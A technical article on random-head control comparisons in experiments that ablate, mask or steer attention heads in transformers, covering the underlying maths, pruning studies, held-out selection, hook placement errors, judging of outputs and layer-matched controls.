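# Random-head controls in steering and ablation experiments on transformer attention heads

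## Attention heads, head sets and the reason for a random comparison

A random-head control is a comparison used in experiments on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Attention heads are the units through which a transformer moves information from one position in its input to another. A large model has a thousand or more of them, and much interpretability research (the attempt to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs) looks for the few that matter for some behaviour. Researchers usually give every head a ranking score, such as how much attention it puts on a certain part of the input. They then interfere with the highest-scoring heads, called the selected set, while the model runs, and measure the change in the output. The control repeats the interference on the same number of randomly chosen heads to estimate how much of the change would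 have happened regardless of which heads were chosen.

### What an attention head computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or small patches of an image) and keeps a vector of numbers for each. Each of its stacked layers computes an update from these vectors and adds it back to them, so the vector at any position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only the heads carry information between positions.

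For the token at position $i$, a head compares a "query" computed from that token's vector $x_i$ with a "key" computed from each token $j$ that it may read. In a model that writes text from left to right, those are the token itself and everything before it. The result of the comparison is the attention logit:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{(W_q x_i)^\top (W_k x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $W_q$ and $W_k$ are matrices that the model learned in training, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax then turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one:

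$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}}}$$

Finally the head takes a "value" $W_v x_j$ from every token, averages the values with these weights, and converts the average with an output projection $W_o$ into a vector that fits the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = W_o \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_v x_j$$

The query and key matrices determine where a head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. The layer sums the outputs of all its heads and adds the total to the residual stream. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) write the computation as this sum in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* It is equivalent to the more common description, in which the layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. The sum is more convenient for experiments because an experimenter can remove one head's term and leave the others unchanged.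 Even if an experimenter removes every head in a layer, the vectors still reach the next layer through the residual connection, as Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) point out in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*.

Researchers identify a head by its layer and its index within that layer. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. So does the base version of BERT, the Google model used in much of the early work. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024. A head set is any group of heads that an experimenter treats together. Its size means little without the model's total, since 100 heads are more than two thirds of those in GPT-2 small but just under a tenth of those in the larger model.

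### Ablating, masking and steering

Ablation removes or replaces what a head contributes. Zero ablation, the simplest form, replaces the head's output with zeros. Michel and colleagues do this by multiplying each head's term in the sum by a variable $\xi_h$ that is 1 for a working head and 0 for an ablated one. However, the head may never produce zeros normally, so the unusual value may affect later layers as much as the missing information does. Mean ablation reduces this problem by substituting the head's average output over many inputs, which removes only what varied with the input. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on some other input, which is a realistic value but carries the wrong information.

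An experimenter can also leave the head running but stop it from attending to certain tokens. This is called masking, or attention knockout. The experimenter subtracts a very large number from the logit $z_{ij}$ for every blocked token $j$, so the softmax gives those tokens a weight of practically zero. Because the weights must still sum to one, the head's attention moves to the remaining tokens.

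Steering pushes the output towards a chosen result. The form that matters most here adds a bias to the attention logits before the softmax. Suppose the input contains several regions (panels of a picture, speakers in a recording) and the experimenter wants the model to respond to one of them. Write $T$ for the tokens of that target region and $O$ for the tokens of the competing regions. For every head in the set,

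$$\tilde z_{ij} = z_{ij} + \beta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[j \in T] - \mathbf{1}[j \in O]\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. All other tokens keep their logits. Because the softmax exponentiates, the bias multiplies the target's weight by $e^{\beta}$ and that of its competitors by $e^{-\beta}$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Take a head that puts 5% of its attention on the target, 25% on the competing regions and 70% on the rest of the prompt. With $\beta = 2$ the target's share rises to about 33%, and with $\beta = 5$ to about 91%. Most of that second gain has to come out of attention that used to go to the rest of the prompt, since the competitors only had 25% to give. With $\beta = 10{,}000$, a common setting, the head reads the target region and nothing else.

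Other steering methods leave attention unchanged and add a vector either to the selected heads' outputs or directly to a layer's residual stream. The residual-stream version does not target specific heads, so its effects can be attributed to a layer but not to a head set.

Masking and steering measure different properties of a head set, which *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) calls necessity and steerability. Necessity is how much the model loses without the heads' attention to the image, and steerability is how far the output follows when that attention moves. A head set can have one property without the other. Steering the heads may change the output even if the model hardly uses them otherwise, or the model may need the heads even if steering them alone can't redirect the output because other heads do the same job.

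### Why a raw effect cannot be read alone

Suppose someone ablates the 100 heads ranked highest by some score in a 1,024-head model, and accuracy falls by 20 points. Some loss was likely whichever heads were chosen, because about a tenth of the model's heads no longer work normally and every layer above them receives sums unlike any it received in training. The drop therefore doesn't show that the score found the heads responsible for the task. As Kadir and Sonntag put it, a masking drop by itself cannot separate heads that carry the relevant evidence from heads that are important for everything.

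The generic damage is hard to predict from the number of heads alone. Kadir and Sonntag picked 200 of a model's 1,152 heads at random and masked their attention to text while the model answered a question that it could solve from the text. The probability of the right answer fell by 0.72. When they masked the same heads' attention to the image, on a question about the image, the probability fell by only 0.006.

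Steering has a similar problem. A strong bias makes any head attend to the target region and copy something from it into the residual stream, even if the head didn't attend to that region before. If a hundred heads do this, the output may well drift towards the region's content. If so, the steering's success is partly due to the bias itself.

Without a random comparison, researchers can also underestimate an effect. A two-point drop may be a real sign that the selected heads do something particular if removing a hundred random heads causes no drop at all.

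Each case lacks a counterfactual, which is the effect the same intervention would have had on a head set of the same size chosen without the ranking score. A random control set provides an estimate of this effect. The experimenter draws heads at random from a pool, usually all heads outside the selected set, and applies the same intervention to them at the same strength, with the same test items and measure of success. The selected set then differs from the control in how its heads were chosen and in any properties that come with that choice. Only the part of the effect that exceeds the control's can count as evidence for the ranking.

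High-scoring heads tend to cluster in certain layers, and a head's layer can itself affect how much the head matters. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that heads in the highest layers are typically less important than those lower down, because the token vectors there have grown so similar that attention does little more than average them. Random heads drawn from the whole network may therefore be an unfair comparison, so careful studies draw them from the same layers as the selected set, and some also match the heads' attention. A single draw is only one sample, but repeated draws give a distribution of control results with which to compare the selected set's result.

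### The pruning studies of 2019 and after

The worry that randomly chosen heads might work as well as carefully selected ones goes back to work on pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from a trained English-to-French translation model and measured the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches reference translations. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations. Many layers could work with only one head.

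The redundancy had limits. Keeping only the best head in the last layer of attention from the decoder (the part that generates the translation) to the encoder lowered the translation score by more than 13 BLEU points. Removing heads from across the whole network, starting with the least important, Michel and colleagues could take out up to 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that. This matters for the random comparison because an ablation below the threshold may do nothing if the rest of the model compensates, while a larger one does damage that may have little to do with the task under study.

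Voita and colleagues attached a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads of another translation model and continued training with a penalty on open gates, so that the model learned to close those it needed least. It closed 38 of them, with a loss of 0.15 BLEU. The heads that stayed open longest had roles that a person could describe: attending to a neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation such as verb to subject, or picking out the rarest words in the sentence.

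*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) attributes the two studies' apparent disagreement about whether interpretable heads are the important ones to different meanings of "important". Michel and colleagues held all other heads fixed, while Voita and colleagues let the others adapt, and some functions moved from one head to another during pruning. Experimenters who steer or ablate heads in a trained model hold the other heads fixed, like Michel and colleagues, so their results describe the heads given the rest of the network as it stands. A different result after retraining would not contradict them.

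Soon afterwards, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested random head sets in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, asking whether one could ignore importance and prune at random. They could remove half of BERT's heads with an average loss of under one percentage point of accuracy, and three quarters of a translation model's heads with a loss of less than one BLEU point. They also compared pruning plans that spared the layers earlier work had called important with plans that targeted those layers. With half the heads removed, the translation model scored 29.01 BLEU when those layers were spared and 29.35 when they were targeted, against 29.09 for the full model. However, Budhraja and colleagues fine-tuned every model after pruning, which gave the remaining heads a chance to compensate, so these results may not carry over to ablating heads at run time.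 Location also mattered, as BERT's performance fell more when it lost its middle layers than when it lost equally many at the top and bottom.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, came close to the modern control. They masked BERT's least important heads and feed-forward blocks for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance, then compared the surviving "good" subnetwork with a sampled one of the same size. The sampled subnetworks did considerably worse, although fine-tuning brought them back to a comparable level on many tasks. However, they were bad by design, because Prasanna and colleagues filled them mainly with components that had been masked. A random control set should instead be drawn without regard to the ranking, or from all heads except the selected ones.

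Their experiments also cast doubt on ranking heads by importance. According to The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an article on the same work, most heads had equally low importance scores, and for about 70% of heads, survival varied between random seeds nearly as much as a coin toss would. A list of "top" heads can thus contain a few that clearly rank highest, followed by many in nearly arbitrary order. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) also finds redundancy in a simplified mathematical model of attention, where a network with $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features to track can lose about $H - F$ heads without serious harm, leaving roughly one head per feature.

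### Three studies from 2026

Recent work has moved from pruning heads to using them to control model behavior, and from text-only models to ones that also take images or audio. Three studies from 2026 use closely related scores and nearly the same attention bias, so they are unusually easy to compare.

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, study how a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and writes text, keeps track of the part of the image it is describing. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152. They show it strips of six comic panels and ask in turn what is happening in each panel. For every head they record $A_{k,j}$, the share of the last prompt token's attention that falls on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$. The gaze score is the average over the matching pairs:

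$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

The gaze heads are the 100 heads with the highest scores, averaged over 500 strips. To steer them, Gandikota and Bau apply the bias above at a strength of 10,000, with one panel as the target and the other five as competitors. They then ask about the main event of the whole strip, so an answer about only the target panel suggests that the steering worked. They do this for all six panels of 500 new strips. Another language model judges which panel each answer fits best, and incoherent answers count as failures. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The random control applies the same bias to 100 heads from layers 20 to 35 that are not gaze heads.

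Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, applies the design to audio. Six people read aloud in turn in a 33.5-second recording, and the model must describe what one of them talks about. Chance is again one in six. Das tests three audio language models: Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, with 1,024 heads each, and SALMONN, with 1,600. A program compares each description with the six transcripts and abstains if none fits, which counts as a miss. Das also uses a written version of the task to rank the heads of a text-only model, either the audio model's base or a relative of that base. The heads at the highest-ranked positions in the audio model then form a selected set chosen without using audio.

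The study's other question is how to rank. Das calls the gaze score a head's *mass* and sets it against *selectivity*, which divides by all the attention that the head pays to any segment of the recording:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{A_{k,k}}{\sum_j A_{k,j}}$$

A head that puts 10% of its attention on each of the six speakers, whatever the question, has a mass of 0.10 and a selectivity of 0.17, the lowest value expected from a head that ignores the question. Another head puts 2% on the speaker in question and 0.1% on each of the others, so its mass is 0.02 but its selectivity is 0.8. Ranking by mass puts the first head higher, even though it never responds to the question. Gandikota and Bau considered a normalised score like selectivity but decided against it, because a head that gives almost no attention to the image could still get a perfect score. The objections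 to mass and to selectivity are both sound, and it is hard to say in advance which kind of mistake is worse. Das compares both rankings in the same steering test, along with random head sets.

Kadir and Sonntag extend the question from two scores to twelve. Ranking heads by their attention to an image region involves choices that usually go unmentioned, and Kadir and Sonntag vary three of them on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The query either names a position ("the N-th panel from the left") or describes an object ("Find the truck"). The attention comes from the last prompt token, the query tokens, or the tokens of the generated answer. The images are either comic panels or photographs. Each combination yields its own top 100 heads. The combinations include the gaze score's recipe (position query, last prompt token).

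Each of the twelve head sets then faces a steering test and a masking test. For steering, the model sees a two-by-two grid of images and a question with four lettered options. Let $c$ be the letter of the correct option and $d$ that of a wrong one. The Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering score, or CERS, is

$$\mathrm{CERS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)\big]$$

where $S \to c$ means that the bias points the head set $S$ at the image belonging to $c$. The score subtracts one steered run from another, so any preference that the model had for $c$ beforehand cancels, as does any disturbance that does not depend on direction. It says nothing yet about whether other heads would have steered as well.

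In the masking test, the model answers a four-option question about a single photograph while the selected heads cannot read any image token. The Necessity Contrast Score (NCS) is the fall in the probability of the correct answer on a photograph that shows the right object, minus the fall on an unrelated photograph that shows none of the four options. The subtraction was meant to remove the effect of generic damage, but it removes little of it, as Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge, because the model is already close to guessing with the unrelated photograph. The probability of the correct answer there is 0.22, against 0.995 with the right photograph, so it has little room to fall. Ruling out generic damage therefore depends mostly on comparisons with other head sets. Kadir and Sonntag compare each of the twelve selected sets with at least 20 random sets that match it in the number of heads in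 each layer, and they also use some sets that they built to cause generic damage.

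## Selecting heads, applying the intervention and measuring the effect

Flaws elsewhere in the experiment can create or hide a difference between the selected heads and the random ones, and drawing more random sets won't correct this. The experimenter may have selected the heads using the same items that later test them, the code may change something other than those heads, or the score may be unable to detect a drop in performance.

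### Separate data for choosing and testing heads

A head's measured effect is its true effect plus an error that depends on which items the experimenter used. Ranking heads by measured effect puts some at the top because their errors were favourable. Those errors don't recur on new items, so the average measured effect of the selected heads falls.

Suppose that a model has 1,024 heads and that the true effect of ablating one varies between heads with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point of accuracy. Suppose also that the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. If both follow a normal distribution, the 100 heads with the largest measured effects will show an average of about 2.5 points, but their true average is only 1.25. In general, the expected true effect is the measured effect multiplied by

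$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects and $\sigma$ that of the errors. If no head had any effect at all, the top 100 would still show an average of about 1.8 points.

The average effect of a hundred randomly drawn heads is about zero on both the selection items and new items. Because these heads were drawn without using the measurements, favourable and unfavourable errors are equally likely. Reusing the selection items therefore inflates the measured effect of the selected heads but not that of the random heads.

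*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls it circular analysis, or double dipping, when a researcher uses the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric brain imaging, illustrates how large the error can be with a simulation of 160 subjects in two groups. Each subject had 20,000 random numbers unrelated to the group, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Choosing the numbers that differed between the groups in the full data raised a standard classifier's test accuracy to 91%. When the choice used only the training subjects, accuracy was between 45% and 56%.

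The bias is most direct when the ranking score is the ablation effect itself. An attention score such as the gaze score differs from the steering result, so its errors matter only to the extent that the two vary together from item to item. The bias is probably smaller in that case, but new items are easy enough to obtain that there is little reason to rely on its being small.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) gives GPT-2 small four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, which the model should continue with the fourth. Huang generated 200 such examples and split them into two halves before computing any effect. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn on the discovery half, picked the five whose removal hurt performance most, and measured those five again on the held-out half. The heads ranked almost identically on the two halves,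 with a rank correlation of 0.974, so noise played little part in this ranking. However, Huang tried only one partition.

Das ranked heads on the first 50 recordings and ran the main steering tests on recordings from the hundredth onwards. Repeating the ranking for Ultravox on other recordings gave 94 of the same 100 heads. As Das notes, this shows only that the measurement is precise, and a precise score can still measure the wrong thing.

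Selection often has several stages, and none of them should use the test items. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranks 784 heads by attention, ablates the top 32 one at a time on a separate set of prompts, keeps eight, and tests those on 256 further prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also selects heads in stages, using 96 prompts, and evaluates them on 192 others. The same rule covers anything else the experimenter picks by looking at results, such as the number of heads or the strength of the bias. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a point early in training when a model does worse than chance on a naming task. Picking the worst checkpoint and reporting its score on the same prompts would exaggerate the dip, so the study picks the checkpoint with one set of names and tests it with another.

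Testing on new items doesn't help if the same faulty measure is used to select the heads and to test them. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, re-examines a method for finding heads responsible for social bias. The model answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and a response is labelled unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines. The method uses these labels both to choose the heads and to judge whether ablating them helped. In one of Alam's prompt conditions, the label matched whether the response contained a group's name for 59 of 60 responses. Heads that affect whether the model names a group could therefore be selected and pass the ablation test without having anything to do with bias. Adding a second, differently built measure of the behaviour would guard against this.

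### Removing the intended head and nothing else

Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a small function that reads or changes the values passing through a chosen point in the model. The hook's position matters a great deal because of the output projection.

Write $u_h$ for head $h$'s weighted average of values at some position. Standard code uses the joined form of the layer's computation, with one matrix for all $H$ heads:

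$$y = W_O \begin{bmatrix} u_1 \\ \vdots \\ u_H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_o^{(h)} u_h$$

Each head has its own slice of the vector before the multiplication, so setting that slice to zero removes exactly $W_o^{(h)} u_h$ from the sum. The multiplication mixes contributions from all heads into every number in $y$, so no slice of $y$ belongs to a single head.

Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce one number, $u_1 = 3$ and $u_2 = 1$, and a projection that outputs $u_1 + 2u_2$ and $u_1 - u_2$. The layer's output is $(5, 2)$. Setting $u_1$ to zero before the projection removes the first head and gives $(2, -1)$. Setting the first number of the layer's output to zero instead gives $(0, 2)$, which removes part of both heads' contributions and leaves the rest of the first head's contribution in place.

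The mistake is easy to make because the dimensions fit. GPT-2 small has vectors of 768 numbers and twelve heads of 64 numbers each, so the projection's output divides into twelve equal slices, as its input does. The code runs without an error and the model's output changes. Huang found the mistake in existing code and compared the wrong and right versions on the copying task. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the top five heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no overlap.

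A random control can't reveal that the experimenter has zeroed the wrong slices of the layer's output. If the same error affects selected and random heads, the comparison is fair and may give a clear result, but it is between arbitrary parts of that output.

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only 4 sets of keys and values. Editing one set of values would change seven heads together, so Alam indexes heads by query and edits the input to the projection, where each head still has its own slice. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) does the same and computes the width of a slice from the projection's actual input rather than assuming it.

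Several quick tests catch errors of this kind, although each misses some:

- Huang runs tests on a small model before every experiment. They check that the hook zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input, that every other number there stays the same, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. This catches the projection error.
- *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* removes heads cumulatively in several different orders and checks that all the curves meet once no heads are left. That can expose a head that the code skips. It would not expose the projection error, because zeroing every slice after the projection also leaves nothing.
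- Alam requires the model's next-token probabilities to shift by a minimum amount, and its text to change, before each ablation run. This catches a hook that does nothing, but the wrongly placed hook would pass.
- Das checks in every steering run that the attention weights with the hook differ from those without it. One can go further and compare the new weights with those that the softmax formula predicts for the chosen bias.

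A hook that does nothing is dangerous because the results look like a real finding that the heads have no effect. Alam discarded two runs because the ablation was inactive. In the first, another step of the analysis had silently detached the hooks. In the second, the check on the ablation had itself switched it off before the model began generating text. If random sets go through the same broken code, they will also show no effect, and the experimenter may report a tie between the selected and random heads. Alam's code now confirms that the ablation is active at the start of each run and again at intervals.

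The intervention also has to continue while the model generates its answer, because the model computes attention again for each new token. Alam found that ablating a head only at the last token of the prompt removes almost nothing. Das applies the attention bias both while the model processes the prompt and while it generates the answer.

### A measure with room to move

Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong and ignores how close the model came to the other outcome. In Huang's two tasks, GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0.0% of a set of additions with numbers up to 20. Ablation cannot lower accuracy on the additions, so it would stay at zero for both selected and random heads, whatever they contribute to the answer. On the copying task, accuracy would fall if the damage were large enough, but ablating a head could do considerable damage before the most probable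 word changed.

Huang therefore uses the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, summed over its tokens if there are several. On the copying task this averages −0.83, a typical probability of 0.44 for the right word. A word with that probability is usually the most likely one, and it might still be at half that probability. Ablating one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which cut the probability of the right word by about a third. On the additions the average is −7.44, a probability of roughly 0.06%, which can still fall.

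A difference in log-probability may be too small to change anything the model writes, and a few items with extremely low probabilities can dominate the average. Reporting accuracy alongside log-probability shows whether the output also changed.

If a task has a fixed set of candidate answers, comparing their probabilities is another way to avoid a floor effect. The naming task in *Copying Before Suppression* is indirect object identification, a standard test case in interpretability. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right continuation is the name that has occurred only once. At the worst checkpoint of a small model, Pythia 160M, the most probable next token was neither name on 98.67% of prompts, so ordinary accuracy would have been almost zero. But the model consistently favored the repeated name, whose average probability was about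 twice that of the correct one. In a forced choice between the two, the correct name won on 32% of prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Such a score can rise or fall, though it compares two answers that the model would hardly ever write at that stage.

### Judges that abstain and judges that must choose

Steering experiments often let the model generate text freely, and a judge, which is either a program or another model, then classifies the text by which target it fits. The results can be quite different depending on whether the judge may abstain or must always assign a target, mainly because interventions sometimes produce text that fits none of the targets.

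Das's judge can abstain, and abstentions count as misses. Das also scored the same outputs with a forced choice, which raised accuracy because it left no abstentions. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a model that describes the wrong speaker from one that describes nobody recognisable, so Das also reports the share of unplaceable descriptions. For Ultravox, this share was 40.0% without intervention, 1.0% when Das steered the heads with the highest selectivity, and 69.7% with the heads ranked by mass. If a forced judge had assigned those 69.7% at random, one in six would have counted as a success, adding nearly 12 points of accuracy to a head set that mostly produced unplaceable text.

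Counting unclassifiable output as not showing the target behavior is cautious when the intervention is meant to increase that behavior, such as descriptions of the chosen speaker, but when the intervention is meant to reduce it, the same rule makes damage to the model look like success. When Alam ablated one set of selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 25 of 80 answers became impossible to classify. Among the remaining 55, the rate of unfair answers was 0.582, down from 0.708. This was the only drop in any of Alam's tests of the selected heads, and Alam attributes it to broken output rather than to less bias. Had the broken answers counted as "not unfair", the rate would have been 0.40. Alam leaves them out of the denominator, reports their number, and excludes any run in which they exceed 20%. Excluding those runs matters because the rate appeared to improve even with the broken answers left out.

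An intervention can also change the judge's accuracy. Alam's judge, a program, read only the first 250 characters of an answer. It agreed with a human annotator on 91% of answers within this limit and on 70% of longer ones. Ablating the selected heads more than doubled the length of the answers, and on Qwen the share over the limit rose from 14% to 48%. A judge validated on normal output may therefore be less accurate on output produced under the intervention. For this reason, Alam's validation sample included answers from ablated models.

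### Zero, mean or resample ablation

The ablation types from the first section can give different results about which heads matter. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes a head's average output along with its variation. Mean ablation keeps the average.

Suppose one head's output is always close to 10 and another's varies between −2 and 2 around an average of zero. Zero ablation changes the first head's output much more than the second's, so the first is likely to look more important. Mean ablation reverses the order, because the first head's average is nearly identical to its actual output. Only the second head's output carries information about the input, but the first head's constant output may still matter, because the later layers were trained with it present. Zero ablation is suited to testing whether the model depends on the head at all, and mean ablation to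 testing whether it depends on the information the head carries about a particular input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from ablating a head. Deletion is the loss of information that the head carried. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value, which may resemble the head's output for a different input (a risk with resample ablation) or contradict what the other heads carry (a risk with zero ablation). To estimate how much spoofing contributes, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. Like zero, this constant carries no information about the input, so any additional damage from zero ablation must be due to spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks on indirect object identification. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% of the loss from zero ablation,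 33% of the loss from mean ablation and 18% of the loss from resample ablation.

The ablation types also ranked the components differently. As a reference, Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, so that little changes except the information the task requires. Mean and resample ablation each had a rank correlation of 0.83 with this reference. Zero ablation had a correlation of only 0.59, so its list of top heads could be quite different. The reference isn't ground truth, however, and it is only available when one can write such paired sentences.

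*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used the same task and model but had a more definite target, the known backup heads, which take over when the main heads are removed. It ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, then computed how often a backup head ranked above another head, where chance is 0.5. The score was 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resample ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation. The study's own ranking, which tests heads in combination, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 whichever ablation type it used. Strong dependence on the ablation type may therefore indicate a weak ranking.

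In other cases the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B it had identified as most important for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the spread between test samples. *ObserverBench* found that its selected heads mattered more than matched controls under both types of ablation. Both results concern a few heads with large effects. The disagreements come from ranking all the heads in a model, because most have small effects and a change of method can easily reorder them.

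No type of ablation is a safe default. Mean ablation avoids the most unnatural values, but in preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!* it often separated the groups of heads only weakly, and the paper uses zero ablation instead. Huang used only zero ablation and names this as a limitation. Four of Huang's five selected heads are in the first two layers, where an unusual value can disturb the most later layers. The mean also needs a definition, because it depends on which prompts and token positions are averaged. For its copying experiment, *Copying Before Suppression* computes the mean from prompts used neither to choose heads nor to test them.

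The simplest safeguard against spoofing is to repeat the main comparison with a second type of ablation. Ablating random heads also causes spoofing, so a random-head control already accounts for some of it. The control accounts for all of it only if the random heads' outputs are about as large as the selected heads' outputs and about as unusual once replaced.

### The same procedure for every head set

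The selected set and the random sets should go through the same function, with only the list of heads changing, so that token positions, text generation settings and everything else stay the same. If the function replaces outputs with means, each head should get its own mean, computed from the same prompts. The experimenter should fix any intervention strength tuned on the selected set before using the test items, because trying more values on that set alone would bias the comparison in its favor.

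Selected and random head sets need to be scored the same way, including the rules for discarding results. Alam's 20% limit on unclassifiable answers removed one of ten random sets on Qwen, two of ten on Llama, and one selected set. If the limit had applied only to random sets, a selected set that broke the model would have been compared only with random sets that did not.

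## Choosing what the random heads must share with the selected heads

Random heads can differ from the selected heads in more than their ranking score. For example, they may come from earlier layers or attend less to the image, and either difference could explain why intervening on them has a smaller effect. Experimenters can rule out one of these explanations by drawing only random sets that resemble the selected set in the relevant property, but explanations based on unmatched properties remain possible.

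Write $E(S)$ for the effect of intervening on the selected set $S$, and $m(S)$ for the matched properties, such as the number of heads. The experimenter draws control sets $C$ at random from all the sets in the pool for which

$$m(C) = m(S)$$

The null hypothesis is that $E(S)$ is typical of such sets. If $E(S)$ is far larger than the control effects, the properties in $m$ alone cannot explain it, but any property outside $m$ still might.

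### The number of heads

A size-matched control has as many heads as the selected set but need not match it in any other way. It tests the null hypothesis that any $K$ heads would have had the same effect. Kadir and Sonntag describe one such control, from a study of "visual retrieval heads", which used 20 random heads from outside the selected set. If the selected heads have a larger effect than the control, the number of heads can't explain the difference, but the ranking used to select them may have found only the right layers.

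Suppose a model has 32 layers of 32 heads. Ablating a head lowers accuracy by 0.3 points in the middle eight layers and by 0.1 points anywhere else, and the losses add up. Heads are selected with a ranking score that always favors the middle layers but is no better than chance within those layers. Ablating the top 100 heads lowers accuracy by 30 points. Of the 924 remaining heads, 156 are in the middle layers, so a random set of 100 contains about 17 of these, and ablating it lowers accuracy by about 13 points. The selected set's loss is more than twice as large, although the score carries no information about the heads within a layer.

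Depth affects even a simple count, such as the number of heads that two rankings have in common by chance, which Das wanted to know. Two random sets of 100 heads from Ultravox's 1,024 share about 10 on average. When one of the sets must come from the same layers as the selected heads, the expected number is about 20, because the selected heads cluster in the middle of the network.

### The layers

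In a band-matched control, the random heads come from the range of layers that the selected heads span. If the selected heads outperform them, that rules out the explanation that any heads from that part of the network would have worked. This is only a good test if the selected heads are spread fairly evenly over the range, and usually they aren't.

Gandikota and Bau drew their random heads from layers 20 to 35, while most gaze heads are in layers 20 to 28. Suppose that 90 of the 100 gaze heads are in layers 20 to 28 and the other 10 are in layers 29 to 35. Excluding the gaze heads leaves 198 heads in layers 20 to 28 and 214 in layers 29 to 35, so more than half of a typical random set would come from the higher layers. If heads in the highest layers matter less, as *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* argues, the gaze heads have an advantage over the random heads because of their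 layers, regardless of their gaze scores.

In Das's work on Ultravox, one set of steered heads came from the right range of layers but sat at the wrong depth within it. Das steered the 50 heads that attended most to the audio, chosen from the layers spanned by the 100 selectivity-ranked heads but excluding those 100. Steering them reached the chosen speaker on only 1.7% of trials. This could mean that steering high-attention heads is harmful, but their depth could equally explain the failure, because their average layer was 12.9, where there are almost no selectivity-ranked heads.

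A layer-matched control has exactly as many heads in each layer as the selected set. If the selected set outperforms it, that rules out the null hypothesis that the layers alone determine the effect. Layer-matched and band-matched controls can give very different results. Das drew both kinds for sets of 100 heads on Ultravox, and both band-matched sets steered better than eight of the ten layer-matched sets. A selected set that scored between those eight and the two band-matched sets would have steered worse than the band-matched control but better than most of the layer-matched sets.

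Matching layers exactly can also make an apparent finding disappear. Das split the 100 Ultravox heads chosen by selectivity ranking into two halves by their attention to the audio. The half that attended less steered to the chosen speaker on 85.0% of trials and the other half on 64.7%, so attention to the audio looked like a disadvantage. The gap was due to the heads' depth. When Das matched the halves on depth, the rates were 68.7% and 67.7%, although one half still put 2.5 times as much attention on the audio.

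A weaker match can make the control harder to beat. Kadir and Sonntag compared each of their selected sets with 20 layer-matched random sets and 20 random sets of the same size drawn from any layer. They ranked the heads for one selected set by attention from the tokens of the generated answer, using photographs and questions that described an object. That set had a CERS (their steering score) of 0.102, while the layer-matched sets averaged 0.084 and the sets from any layer averaged 0.331. The control matched only for size therefore steered much better than the selected set. For another selected set, the two control averages were close, at 0.147 and 0.132.

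An experimenter who has both controls can separate the contribution of the layers from that of the heads within them:

$$E(S)-\bar E_{\text{size}} = \big(E(S)-\bar E_{\text{layer}}\big) + \big(\bar E_{\text{layer}}-\bar E_{\text{size}}\big)$$

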